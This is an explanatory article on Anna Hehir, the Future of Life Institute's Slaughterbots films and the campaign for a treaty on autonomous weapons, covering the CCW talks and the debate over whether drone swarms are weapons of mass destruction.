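# Anna Hehir, the Slaughterbots films and the campaign against autonomous weapons

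## The two films and Anna Hehir's role at the Future of Life Institute

*Slaughterbots* (2017) and *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* (2021) are short fictional films about weapons that find and kill people without a human controlling them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released both to win support for an international treaty on autonomous weapons. FLI is a US nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on extreme risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. Anna Hehir now runs its work on military AI and speaks for the treaty campaign in the press and around UN meetings. *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!* (Munro and Hehir, 2026) gives her title as Head of Military AI Governance. Other people made the two films, which both predate the earliest dated record of Hehir at FLI.

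### Autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Russell (2022), the Berkeley computer scientist who started the first film, compares it to a chess program. People write and start the program, but nobody chooses the individual moves, which depend on positions the programmers never saw. Similarly, whoever launches an autonomous weapon does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, because that depends on what its camera picks up later.

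Russell's example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish multicopter about the size of a dinner plate. According to a 2021 UN report, Kargus in Libya in 2020 "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating members of one faction. Russell counts this as an autonomous attack. TNW's *‘Slaughterbots’ are a step away from your neighborhood* (2021) reports only that such weapons may already have killed soldiers without an operator's permission. That caution seems right because, as Munro and Hehir themselves point out, outsiders cannot fully know how much autonomy a military used in an attack unless that military confirms it.

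A person flies a remotely piloted drone and decides when it attacks. Most of the armed drones that the United States and others have used for years in the Middle East and Africa are of this kind. The same quadcopter could be remotely piloted or autonomous, depending on who or what picks the target. The distinction matters to the campaign because an autonomous fleet, unlike a piloted one, can grow without pilots. Russell also excludes antimissile systems, which choose their own targets, because those targets are missiles and not people.

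FLI aimed both films at talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty in Geneva since 2014. In the first issue of their newsletter, in March 2024, Munro and Hehir counted 127 states parties, leaving 66 UN members outside the discussions. The CCW works by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a decision. Munro and Hehir wrote that this rule has affected the experts' mandate, the number of days they meet each year and whether civil society groups may take part, and that the CCW had produced no new international law for more than 20 years.

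According to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of campaign groups that wants a treaty, nearly all states at one conference spent four days working constructively on the chair's draft. Russia objected throughout to any prohibition or regulation in the text, and the progress collapsed on the last day. A campaign in such a forum gains little from a majority and has to persuade the governments that object or take the question somewhere else.

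### *Slaughterbots* (2017)

Russell had already tried talks at the UN, media interviews and a 2015 open letter signed by thousands of AI researchers. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recalled a senior US defence official saying, in all seriousness, that his experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell and his circle were instead worried that anyone who owned such weapons could launch as many as they liked. Russell thought a video would get this across after slides had failed to.

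Russell wrote a one-page treatment, but little of it survived. Space Digital, a British film and effects company, developed the script, which Matt Wood wrote. Stewart Sugg directed the film, and FLI funded it once the two sides had roughly agreed on a story. Accounts of the first contact differ. Russell remembered happening to meet people who could produce a film, while Prolific North, a business news site for the north of England, reported that FLI approached the company. The title probably came from the production team too. Russell's group had been saying "drones" for want of a better word. This annoyed American officials, who did not want their remotely piloted aircraft drawn into treaty talks.

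The film lasts just under eight minutes and has two storylines. In the first, the chief executive of a fictional firm, StratoEnergetics, presents a palm-sized drone at a Silicon Valley-style product launch. The drone recognises faces and dodges attempts to catch it. The word "slaughterbot" originally referred only to this kind of drone. The executive demonstrates a lethal strike on a mannequin, and the audience, as Vice described the scene, claps and laughs. He plays footage of the drones killing people and assures the audience that "these are all bad guys". He then says that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that a $25 million order now buys enough drones to kill half a city.

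That figure comes from a fictional executive's sales pitch, and it makes sense to treat it as sales talk. The pitch was the production company's idea, not Russell's. Crowder asked whether the executive's claim that nothing could stop the drones was also salesmanship. Russell replied that of course the executive would say that, but added that he himself knew of no effective countermeasure. No working drone appears in the film, and even the one in the executive's hand is computer-generated.

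The second storyline takes place after the launch. Drones attack members of the US Congress, and later university students in several countries. Nobody knows who sent them. Gizmodo described the plot as a weapon falling into the wrong hands and becoming a tool for assassinating politicians, activists and students. In its statement on the film, FLI stressed how hard it would be for governments to prevent that. The selectivity that the executive advertises as a virtue makes the later killings possible.

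Russell then appears on screen for about forty seconds, speaking as himself. He says the film shows what would result from combining and shrinking technologies that already exist. He argues that AI could benefit humanity enormously, "even in defense", but that letting machines choose to kill people would be devastating to security and freedom. Common Dreams (2017) quotes his closing warning that "the window to act is closing fast".

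*The urgent fight to stop Slaughterbots*, FLI's web page for the series, dates the film's release to 13 November 2017. On the same day, the CCW's new group of governmental experts began a week of talks in Geneva, with more than 70 countries present. Cussins (2017), in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, reports that Russell presented the film there at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The film was therefore shown at the UN, but not as part of the states' negotiations.

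Many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the executive's presentation was real. According to Russell, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The states agreed to continue talking the following year, which Russell called a small victory.

### *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* (2021)

FLI released the sequel, produced by Space Film & VFX, on 30 November 2021, two weeks before the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. These conferences take place every five years, and activists saw this one as their best chance of binding limits, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology.

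The first film follows one company's product from a stage presentation into the wrong hands, while the second is largely a montage of mock news reports about autonomous weapons used in various crimes. DroneDJ's *Future of Life Institute continues call to ban AI-powered drone swarms* lists attacks at polling stations, bank robberies, targeted assassinations and killings in nightclubs. Some of the weapons target individuals by face, and others target whole demographic groups. The second film's title imitates a line of computer code, with a condition followed by a command. At the end, two fighters about to kill each other notice that an autonomous drone has spotted them both, and they act together to save themselves.

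The sequel changes the claim as well as the form. The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), the press release for the film, describes a world in which these weapons have become the tool of choice for any group that wants to commit large-scale violence. It uses "slaughterbots" in the wider sense of any autonomous weapon that uses AI to identify, select and kill people. FLI also replies to those who had called the first film unrealistic, saying that slaughterbots in this wider sense had since appeared on the battlefield, but it names no incident. If FLI meant Libya, there is the same uncertainty about how much the machines did by themselves.

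With the sequel, FLI also made a more specific demand. It adopted the International Committee of the Red Cross's proposal for a new, legally binding prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. In *Special Newsletter*, Jones (2021) asked FLI's readers to press their governments by signing an Amnesty International petition before the conference.

The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reports that the conference ended on 17 December without a conclusive agreement. Austria, New Zealand and many other parties had called for a total ban. The United States had offered a non-binding code of conduct instead, and Russia and China had shown little interest in a treaty. Because decisions required consensus, these three countries could prevent an agreement regardless of the film's effect on public opinion.

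### How many people watched

Published audience figures for the first film run from 400,000 to 70 million. Prolific North gave the lower number, for YouTube alone, within days of the release. The count had passed 2 million by 22 December 2017, according to *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), a critique by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. FLI gave the figure of over 70 million in its November 2021 press release.

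The last two numbers are four years apart, and a film can gain many more views in that time. They probably differ in scope too. FLI did not say which platforms its total covered or how it added up the views, so nobody outside the organisation can check the total against the YouTube count.

The sequel's audience figures were published much closer together, which makes it easier to see how they depend on the platforms counted. The YouTube upload had passed 2 million views by 8 December 2021. DroneDJ reported more than 3 million, without saying where. Later that month, *FLI December 2021 Newsletter* (Jones, 2021) put the audience at over 10 million people across YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Most of the gap between 2 million and 10 million must come from Facebook and Twitter, unless YouTube viewing grew several times over in under two weeks. The newsletter's figure may also overstate the number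 of people, because platforms count plays, and someone who watched twice or scrolled past a clip on two sites may be counted more than once.

### Anna Hehir

Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist, led FLI's policy and advocacy work on autonomous weapons in 2021 and was its main public representative on the subject. Javorsky explained the aims of the sequel in a long interview alongside Russell and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded FLI. Mark Brakel, then FLI's director of European policy, attended the Review Conference. Hehir does not appear in the press release or the newsletters of that period, and has no published credit for work on either film.

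Hehir came to the subject from diplomacy rather than a technical field, with training suited to influencing governments. The Future of Life Institute's staff biography, *Anna Hehir*, lists six years with Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, as a policy officer at the embassy in France, and a period at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs in Geneva. That office later issued the programme for the UN talks on autonomous weapons held in New York in May 2025. Hehir also managed advocacy campaigns for the Fair Internship Initiative and the Oaktree Foundation, and has a bachelor's in French and Modern Standard Arabic from the University of Melbourne and a master's in human rights and humanitarian action from Sciences Po in Paris.

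The biography gives no starting date for Hehir's job at FLI. The earliest dated record of it is a newsletter, Future of Life Institute (2023), which reports that she and Brakel hosted a panel on military AI with Russell at a summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023. She had therefore joined by that date, which was more than five years after the first film and over a year after the second.

Hehir's job title has since become broader. The undated biography calls her Program Manager for Autonomous Weapons Systems. The newsletter's first issue, on 28 March 2024, gives her title as "Lead on Military AI", and a week later Axios' *Anna Hehir* (2024), a podcast episode, introduced her as FLI's autonomous weapons lead. Issues from February to May 2025 give "Head of Military AI". Her present title, Head of Military AI Governance, also appears in Tech Policy Press' *Anna Hehir*, a contributor profile.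 The subject matter has broadened too, and the newsletter's April 2026 issue deals at length with AI systems that help commanders choose targets, which are not autonomous weapons if a person still decides on each attack.

Hehir writes the newsletter with Maggie Munro, an FLI communications strategist, mainly for policymakers, journalists and diplomats. FLI used the first issue to launch Autonomous Weapons Watch, its public database of weapons with autonomous capabilities. In spring 2025, Hehir and Munro announced a third film, *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them*, which features interviews instead of fictional atrocities. The speakers include the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Musa Kabba. According to the newsletter, a majority of UN member states supported a legally binding treaty by then.

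## The argument that cheap drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Russell began arguing only later that autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The campaign first reached him in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed him about its fear that robots would shoot children playing with toy guns. The fear had a legal basis, because international humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians and therefore also weapons that by their nature hit civilians and soldiers alike. A UN report warned that year that autonomous weapons might do this, and the concern helped bring about the first CCW discussion in 2014. Russell came to think that the emphasis on accidental killing had been "a strategic mistake".

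An objection based on poor accuracy weakens over time because engineers can make the weapons more accurate. American and British delegates in Geneva even used accuracy to argue for the weapons, saying that automated target identification would spare civilians. Russell replies that this argument assumes states would use autonomous weapons much as they now use piloted drones. If more parties used them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even as each weapon became more accurate.

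He also doubted that appeals to morality and honour would sway governments that trust no other government to act morally or honourably. He therefore looked for an argument from national self-interest for his 2015 talk to the CCW, and asked what kinds of weapon AI would make possible.

### From autonomy to scale

Russell argues that without a human on board or behind the trigger, a weapon can be far smaller, cheaper and more agile than a tank, an attack helicopter or a soldier with a gun. This is not unique to autonomous weapons, because remote piloting also takes the person out of the aircraft. His argument depends mainly on the next step, that nobody has to supervise an autonomous weapon after launch, so whoever owns a million of them can send them all at once.

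Russell takes the term "scalable" from computing. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), he explains that a system is scalable if a thousand times the hardware does a thousand times the work. Google, for example, answers billions of queries a day by adding computers, not staff. Autonomous weapons are scalable in the same way, so the harm grows with the number launched.

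Suppose an attacker wants 10,000 drones in the air at the same time. With small piloted drones, at one pilot each, that would take 10,000 pilots. Autonomous drones need no pilots, so if one person could prepare 100 of them for launch (a figure chosen only for illustration), 100 people could launch the whole fleet. Russell has heard that a large military drone needs up to 15 people for launch, recovery, maintenance, navigation and targeting, which would mean up to 150,000 people for 10,000 drones. Using that figure would exaggerate the difference autonomy makes, because small drones need far fewer people and an autonomous fleet also needs maintenance.

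Those 100 people could also fly 10,000 piloted drones, but only 100 at a time, in 100 rounds. Autonomy lets the attacker use all the drones at once, without having to find and train thousands of pilots. Not needing those pilots matters most for small groups. Russell writes in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* that a terrorist group can deploy only a few remotely piloted weapons but a very large number of autonomous ones.

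The supply of weapons then limits the harm. Russell accepts that nobody can stop people from making autonomous weapons in small numbers, and expects the death toll of a typical attack with them to rise from tens to hundreds. Destroying a city or an ethnic group would take mass production in factories. He thinks mass-produced autonomous weapons would spread as the Kalashnikov rifle did, and he counts 75 million Kalashnikovs in private hands.

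Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant on drones and WMD terrorism who joined Russell on the Future of Life Institute podcast, agreed with him about small quadcopters but not about every kind of swarm. He doubted that swarms combining large ground vehicles, ships and aircraft would spread much beyond the major military powers. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had failed at biological weapons despite having perhaps a billion dollars. Russell answered that several companies already sell autonomous weapons, while none sells biological weapons.

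The WMD claim is therefore about what would exist if states allowed industry to make hundreds of thousands of small autonomous weapons. In early 2021 Russell knew of no demonstration of 10,000 drones acting as one unit, though he thought a crash programme could achieve this in under two years.

### Comparisons with nuclear weapons

Russell concedes that no swarm would match the blast of the largest nuclear bombs, but he thinks swarms would be worse in some other ways, partly because they could select victims by group. He imagines a swarm killing every male aged 12 to 60 in a city, or all members of an ethnic or religious group. The buildings and industry would survive, which makes the weapon more useful to a conqueror. Russell suggests a swarm could hold an area the size of New York by killing a small fraction of its people and then staying.

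The other difference is that swarm attacks could grow gradually, with casualties climbing from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious line. The first use of a nuclear weapon, by contrast, is unmistakable, and other governments can decide in advance how they would respond to it.

*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, treats the same property as an advantage for the user. A state could control how a crisis escalates by sending anything from a handful of drones as a signal to hundreds of thousands against a city. But Kallenborn faces Russell's problem when he considers how outsiders should respond. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he says that 10,000 drones sent against civilians might justify military intervention, while two sent against a military base probably would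 not. He expects that nobody will be able to fix an exact threshold.

### Whether swarms meet the definition

The Commission for Conventional Armaments wrote the standard UN definition of WMD in 1948. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), the definition covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as "any weapons developed in the future which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect". Drone swarms are not among the listed weapons, so they can qualify only under the clause on future weapons.

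Whether drone swarms count as weapons of mass destruction depends largely on which listed weapon they are compared with. The lowest estimate Kallenborn gives for deaths at Nagasaki is 39,000. If each drone killed one person, a swarm would need at least 39,000 drones to match that. He thinks a swarm of a million could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Japan, though far less than the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear weapon ever tested.

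Chemical weapons are an easier standard to meet. Gas attacks killed about 90,000 people in the whole of the First World War, and some toxin attacks have killed only one person, such as the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov, whom an assassin killed with a ricin pellet. Kallenborn objects that if a weapon only had to match the least deadly weapons classed as WMD, handguns would qualify too.

Russell considers it self-evident that a weapon is a WMD if someone can type a command, press return and wipe out a million people. Few people would dispute this, but Russell is assuming that a swarm could kill a million people, which is what the argument is meant to establish. On a reasonable reading of the 1948 definition, a working swarm of many tens of thousands of drones would qualify and one of a few hundred would not. Classification would then depend more on the number of drones than on the type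 of weapon, which makes for an awkward legal category.

Kallenborn tries to get around this problem by asking why governments treat WMD separately. He finds three reasons: the degree of harm, the moral objection to weapons that cannot spare civilians, and unusual ways of killing such as disease or radiation. Swarms do not meet the third, because they kill with ordinary bullets and explosives. He argues that they can meet the first, since an attacker can add drones until the swarm could cause enough casualties to meet any definition of "mass".

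Kallenborn would classify as WMD only swarms that are armed and fully autonomous, meaning that they both move and choose targets by themselves. He sees no moral difference between a swarm whose human operators choose the targets and other long-range weapons. A fully autonomous swarm would have to tell a rake from a rifle, possibly through smoke, and then judge context, because a man with a rifle may be a farmer and a soldier may be too badly wounded to be a lawful target. Kallenborn also points out that drones in a swarm share information, so one drone's mistake about a civilian vehicle could spread to all 10,000.

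Kallenborn's evidence on scale is weaker than it looks. In the Modern War Institute article, he cites Intel's drone displays, which grew from 100 aircraft in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. But he notes in his own study that the drones in a show at the 2018 Olympics followed preprogrammed paths and did not communicate, so they were not a true swarm. Such displays show that one operator can launch thousands of drones, but not that the drones can coordinate an attack. Launching them is enough for Russell's scaling argument if each drone can find its own target, but Kallenborn's definition also requires them to coordinate.

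Kallenborn does not claim to know where the line should fall. *In Defense of ‘WMD’* uses a rough baseline of 1,000 drones, each with the explosive of one hand grenade, and he calls for modelling to replace it. The label would bring these swarms under the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty, which restrict where states may place WMD but do not closely define the term. It might also change how the public reacts to an attack. In a 2012 poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 percent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, rising to 63 percent if Syria used chemical weapons on its own people. However, the poll question named chemical weapons, so it is a guess that calling drones WMD would have the same effect.

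### Selective or indiscriminate

Russell calls the weapons he fears "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". Kallenborn wants to classify them as WMD partly because they cannot discriminate, which seems to contradict Russell's description of them as selective.

Russell and Kallenborn disagree largely because they assume the machine has to recognise different things. Russell's swarm sorts people by visible traits such as sex, approximate age or ethnic appearance. Kallenborn's swarm has to identify lawful targets, which depends on what people are doing and whether they can still fight. A machine could manage the first task and fail at the second. Kallenborn acknowledges this when he warns that some states might want swarms for genocide, because ethnic markers are often visible.

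An army that wants to obey the law also needs more accurate weapons than one bent on massacre, which can accept mistakes. Suppose that a tenth of the people in a city of a million belong to a targeted group, and that the software recognises 90 percent of them but wrongly picks out 10 percent of everyone else. It would mark 90,000 members of the group and 90,000 outsiders. Such a weapon would be selective enough for a murderous government but indiscriminate by any legal standard. The swarm Russell describes, which kills one group and spares the rest, would need much better recognition. If the group is defined by religion, recognising its members from appearance may not be possible at all, because religion often does not show.

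Both claims can be true, but better software would weaken part of Kallenborn's case and strengthen Russell's. Kallenborn, writing in 2020, says that autonomous swarms belong with WMD on moral grounds only until technology lets them tell civilians from combatants. Better software would undermine that argument, just as it undermined the early campaign's warnings about toy guns. Russell's case gets stronger because it rests on scale. But as Kallenborn points out, a definition based only on effect would also include large conventional explosives. Russell therefore needs another reason to single out autonomous weapons, and his best one is that they would be cheap enough for almost anyone to buy.

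### The precedent of biological weapons

An earlier, successful argument against biological weapons also centred on their low cost. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, the biologist Matthew Meselson recalls visiting Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological weapons centre, in 1963. A colonel told him that the army was making anthrax there because it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that a "super cheap strategic weapon" was the last thing the United States should want, since it was in the country's interest to keep strategic weapons too expensive for anyone else. He later made this argument in papers for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser.

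Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same, and Britain helped start the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention. Russell hopes that both governments will eventually see that they have already accepted the argument against cheap WMD. They had not seen it in 2015, when his talk in Geneva delighted the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not the Americans or the British, who he suspects cared more about keeping their military lead.

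Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is only a partial precedent for drone swarms. Both raise the danger of cheap weapons in enemy hands, but biological weapons were also hard to use in battle, which Russell acknowledges was another reason for giving them up. Kallenborn adds that armies feared the weapons would blow back on their own side. A swarm that could select its victims would lack that drawback, so the more selective Russell's weapon is, the less it resembles the ones Nixon gave up.

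The convention also had no verification system, and the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that he accepts the American objection to treaties of that kind. He wants the firing circuit to be physically separate from the onboard computer, because a software update could otherwise turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. He also wants a fixed ratio of control stations to weapons, so that an army with millions of drones and five control stations could not pretend that people were controlling the drones.

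### A ban on small weapons only

In late 2019 Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house to look for a way past the deadlock. After making no progress for a while, they considered banning only weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload. Their model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russians had invented a musket ball that exploded after entering its victim, and Russia's diplomats called the meeting that agreed the ban because they feared an arms race. Russell says the ban still holds, at least approximately.

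On the podcast he mentioned 5 or 20 kilograms as a possible minimum payload. Either would rule out the Kargu, which carries just over one kilogram, and permit Israel's Harpy 2, a loitering missile that carries about 23.

Russell says that such a ban could eliminate swarms as WMD while letting the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, so none of them would have to fear that a rival was secretly getting ahead in those. But he says that states would in effect accept the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, that manufacturers would press constantly for smaller weapons, and that a black market would probably appear. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple. The chemical ban even forbids soldiers to use irritants that many countries allow their police to use.

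Russell prefers a total ban but regards the limited one as better than nothing. The WMD argument supports the limited ban more directly, because it is about small, cheap and numerous weapons. An autonomous submarine is none of these, so to justify banning it as well, Russell has to return to the moral principle that he had doubted would persuade the governments that matter.

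## How Anna Hehir argues the case in public

Hehir starts with the moral principle, which Russell had doubted would persuade governments. "Algorithms should not target humans," she told Axios in April 2024, a few weeks before a Vienna conference on autonomous weapons. But she spends most of the interview on practical risks, which differ from those in the films. She describes weapons that misread people, learn from bad data and react to each other too fast for anyone to stop them.

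### Surrender, children and bad data

Soldiers who surrender by raising their hands or waving a white flag are no longer lawful targets. Hehir says humans can take such behaviour into account, but algorithms cannot interpret it in a split second. Her next example is about mercy. Killing a child who is taking part in the fighting may not break international law, so a machine that followed the law exactly could shoot the child, but Hehir says a human soldier "would never do that".

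The interviewer, Niala Boodhoo, pointed out that soldiers do kill children in current wars. Hehir's "never" is too strong, but the example supports the more modest claim that some soldiers hold their fire when the law would let them shoot, whereas a machine guided only by the legal rules would not.

Hehir also says that armies lack the data to train these weapons properly. She calls targeting software quite crude and compares it to the software that driverless cars use to recognise objects. Car companies can film as many ordinary streets as they like, but an army cannot get its enemy to supply footage. The enemy may also corrupt the data an army does collect, and training exercises differ from real combat.

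Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, similarly said in 2026 that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons (Gulf News, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, 2026). Hehir goes further, saying that a machine equivalent to a human soldier "is not technologically possible". That is a risky claim to rest a treaty on. Raised hands are a visible pose that better software may well learn to spot, but the shortage of battlefield data and the difficulty of judging what a person intends could last longer.

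### Accidental war and the "suicide race"

Boodhoo asked whether machines might make more ethical decisions than soldiers who kill children. Instead of comparing the two, Hehir brought up the related claim that fewer soldiers on the battlefield could save lives, and replied that more weapons make it easier to start a war.

Palmer Luckey, a supporter of autonomous weapons and co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, told CBS News that the choice is "between smart weapons and dumb weapons", in an interview that Common Dreams quotes. If the smart weapon kills fewer bystanders, it is the better one to use in any given attack. Hehir's concern is how many attacks there will be. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) raises the same concern, that wars will become more frequent even if autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than human soldiers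 do. For example, if each war killed 20 percent fewer people but there were 50 percent more wars, total deaths would rise by 20 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, and Hehir's concern does not answer Luckey's claim as it applies to wars that would have happened anyway.

Hehir's main example of an unintended war is one over Taiwan. In her scenario, rival powers fill the surrounding seas with autonomous weapons and keep their own people out of the area. Machines on one side react to something, machines on the other side react to them, and the fighting spreads before any commander understands it. The operators may not even know what data triggered it. Because the major powers involved have nuclear weapons, Hehir fears the clash could end in nuclear war.

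Paul Scharre, who criticised the first film, shares this concern. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he compared the danger to flash crashes in financial markets, where trades happen in milliseconds and people cannot intervene. A "flash war" would escalate in the same way. The last step in Hehir's scenario is the least certain, because she also says that the United States and China both reject letting algorithms launch nuclear weapons. People would still have to decide whether to launch, though perhaps in a hurry and with little idea of what had happened.

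When Boodhoo asked whether the United States would lose a major military advantage to China by holding back, Hehir answered, "It's not an arms race. It's a suicide race." The first of her two reasons was that the technology is unpredictable. She said militaries were once excited about chemical and biological weapons too, but gave them up partly because they could backfire on their own troops. This comparison suits Hehir's case better than Russell's, because an unpredictable swarm might also backfire.

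Her other reason concerns Replicator, a programme the Pentagon announced in August 2023 to acquire thousands of cheap drones to offset China's advantage in numbers. Hehir argues that the United States is staking its security on something other states could easily copy. Her argument would hold even if the drones worked perfectly, and it resembles Meselson's argument against cheap biological weapons. She adds that many states could start such a programme but have not, for ethical reasons. She offers no evidence for that motive, and some of them may have other uses for the money.

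Neither reason addresses what the United States should do if China goes ahead anyway. Hehir answers that both countries would be willing to hold back together. She says that militaries do not want unpredictable systems, and that governments and diplomats have told her privately that they want rules, even if they will not say so in public. Outsiders cannot check those conversations, and later public evidence weighs against her view. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, says both powers are abandoning initiatives meant to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare.

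Hehir also warns that without rules on the use of force, police and border guards will adopt the weapons. She imagines unattended sentry guns that kill people at a border for crossing a line, looking a particular way or wearing particular clothes. The guns could do this while working as their owners intended.

### Failing weapons and frightening films

The border guns are the closest Hehir comes to the films, in which the weapons work frighteningly well. The difference is mostly in who uses the weapons. The killers in the films do not care whether their victims surrender, so a weapon too crude for a lawful army could still suit them.

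Hehir's account conflicts with the first film over how well the machines recognise people. In the film, a drone can find one chosen person by their face, while Hehir describes software that struggles to tell a target from whatever is next to it. A terrorist might not mind hitting the wrong people, but someone who wanted to kill only certain politicians would need much better software than she describes.

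The films' tone has caused a separate dispute. CNN remarked in 2017 that the campaign against autonomous weapons had taken a sensationalistic turn. Russell defends the film by arguing that it displaced the imagery of the *Terminator* films, which had made the subject easy to dismiss. But more than six years after the film's release, Hehir told Axios that when autonomous weapons come up she still often hears about "The Terminator or sci-fi fictional things that don't exist".

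A better argument for using fiction is that imagined scenarios can help carry expert knowledge into journalism and policymaking. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, a scholarly book, describes weapons completely beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility, and people fill the gaps in what they know with such scenarios. But an audience may mistake an imagined scenario for a real product, as many of Russell's AI colleagues did with the fictional executive's presentation.

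When Boodhoo asked at the end of the interview about terrorists using the weapons on a large scale, Hehir said that this "could have happened one or two years ago", but that she wanted to avoid "terrifying people into thinking that this is inevitable". Viewers who think nothing can stop such attacks have little reason to support a treaty. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a web page on its campaign, comes close to the message she wants to avoid when it says the films show "the world we're headed towards".

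Hehir argued that the attacks are not inevitable, saying that terrorists could use biological weapons but do not, because governments created safeguards. This explanation is too simple, because Aum Shinrikyo's failure suggests that biological weapons are also hard to make, whereas autonomous weapons are already on sale.

The Future of Life Institute's third film, which is built on interviews, is closer to Hehir's own approach. The institute published it on 26 March 2025 on the page *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them* (2025), which does not indicate whether she appears in the film.

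It is hard to tell whether any of the films changed people's minds. Audience figures measure only how far a film spread. To measure its effect on opinion, researchers would have to show it to some people, chosen at random, and compare their views afterwards with those of people who were not shown it. Intagliata reported in an older *Scientific American* podcast that 61 percent of adults polled in 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons, up from 56 percent two years before, but the rise could have had many causes. In September 2026 Hehir spoke of "overwhelming public support" for binding rules, which is more than a 61 percent majority would justify.

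### A ban on some weapons and rules for the rest

FLI wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target humans, are highly unpredictable, or function beyond meaningful human control, and would regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a similar combination of bans and regulation. *The machines must not choose who dies* (ICRC, 2026) cites the organization's October 2025 position paper, which calls for a ban on weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking humanitarian law, including unpredictable ones, and for strict regulation of the others.

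The proposal covers both the weapons in the films and the ones Hehir describes. It would ban a drone that uses facial recognition to hunt people, however accurate, because it targets humans. It would also ban an autonomous fleet off Taiwan if nobody could predict its behaviour, even if it attacked only other machines. An antimissile system that its operators understand and can switch off would remain legal under certain rules. A weapon that attacks crewed warships is a harder case, because it identifies a ship as its target but kills the people on board.

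FLI's proposal therefore allows more than the total ban Russell prefers. It still has to be legally binding, which is the point governments can't agree on. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) calls for more nuance than a choice between a treaty and no treaty.

Much would also depend on what counts as human control, because governments could agree to it while meaning different things. The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgement". France rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control", which varies with the system and the situation.

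Hehir says that military operators can come to believe a system is smarter than they are and trust it blindly, which researchers call automation bias. The treaty might miss this problem, because it would not cover a weapon whose operator simply approves whatever the software suggests. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP, in the article Gulf News published, that the Geneva agenda was "very narrow" because it left out much of this. Rickli said American forces had engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran in 2026, with AI helping to generate targets. That is one every 86 seconds around the clock, although many people can review targets at the same time.

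### The case for leaving Geneva

In 2024 Hehir said that Russia and some other military states were using the consensus rule to hold the CCW "hostage". A treaty there would need Russia's agreement, which she did not expect. She wanted to move the talks to the UN General Assembly in New York, where a two-thirds majority is enough. The Assembly also includes countries outside the CCW, particularly in Africa and Asia, where she expects people to encounter these weapons.

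Hehir said the campaign already had the two-thirds majority, but by her own count just over a hundred countries supported the treaty. Two-thirds of the 193 UN members is 129. A hundred or so votes would be enough only if many other states abstained or stayed away, because the General Assembly counts only votes for and against.

A treaty made this way would not bind states that refused to join, probably including some of the main producers. Hehir addressed this objection in a podcast recorded around the UN consultations in New York in May 2025. According to the host's description on Mofibo, an audiobook and podcast service, she explained why a treaty could make a meaningful difference even without key players. The move to New York had partly begun by then. SIPRI notes that policymakers have paid increasing attention to military AI since 2023, including in the General Assembly and the Security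 Council.

### The 2026 negotiations

The campaign nevertheless made another attempt in Geneva. The CCW's expert group had spent three years on a "set of elements" for a possible agreement, and its last session ended in September 2026. On 4 September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that an agreement was in doubt. The group adopted a text early the next morning.

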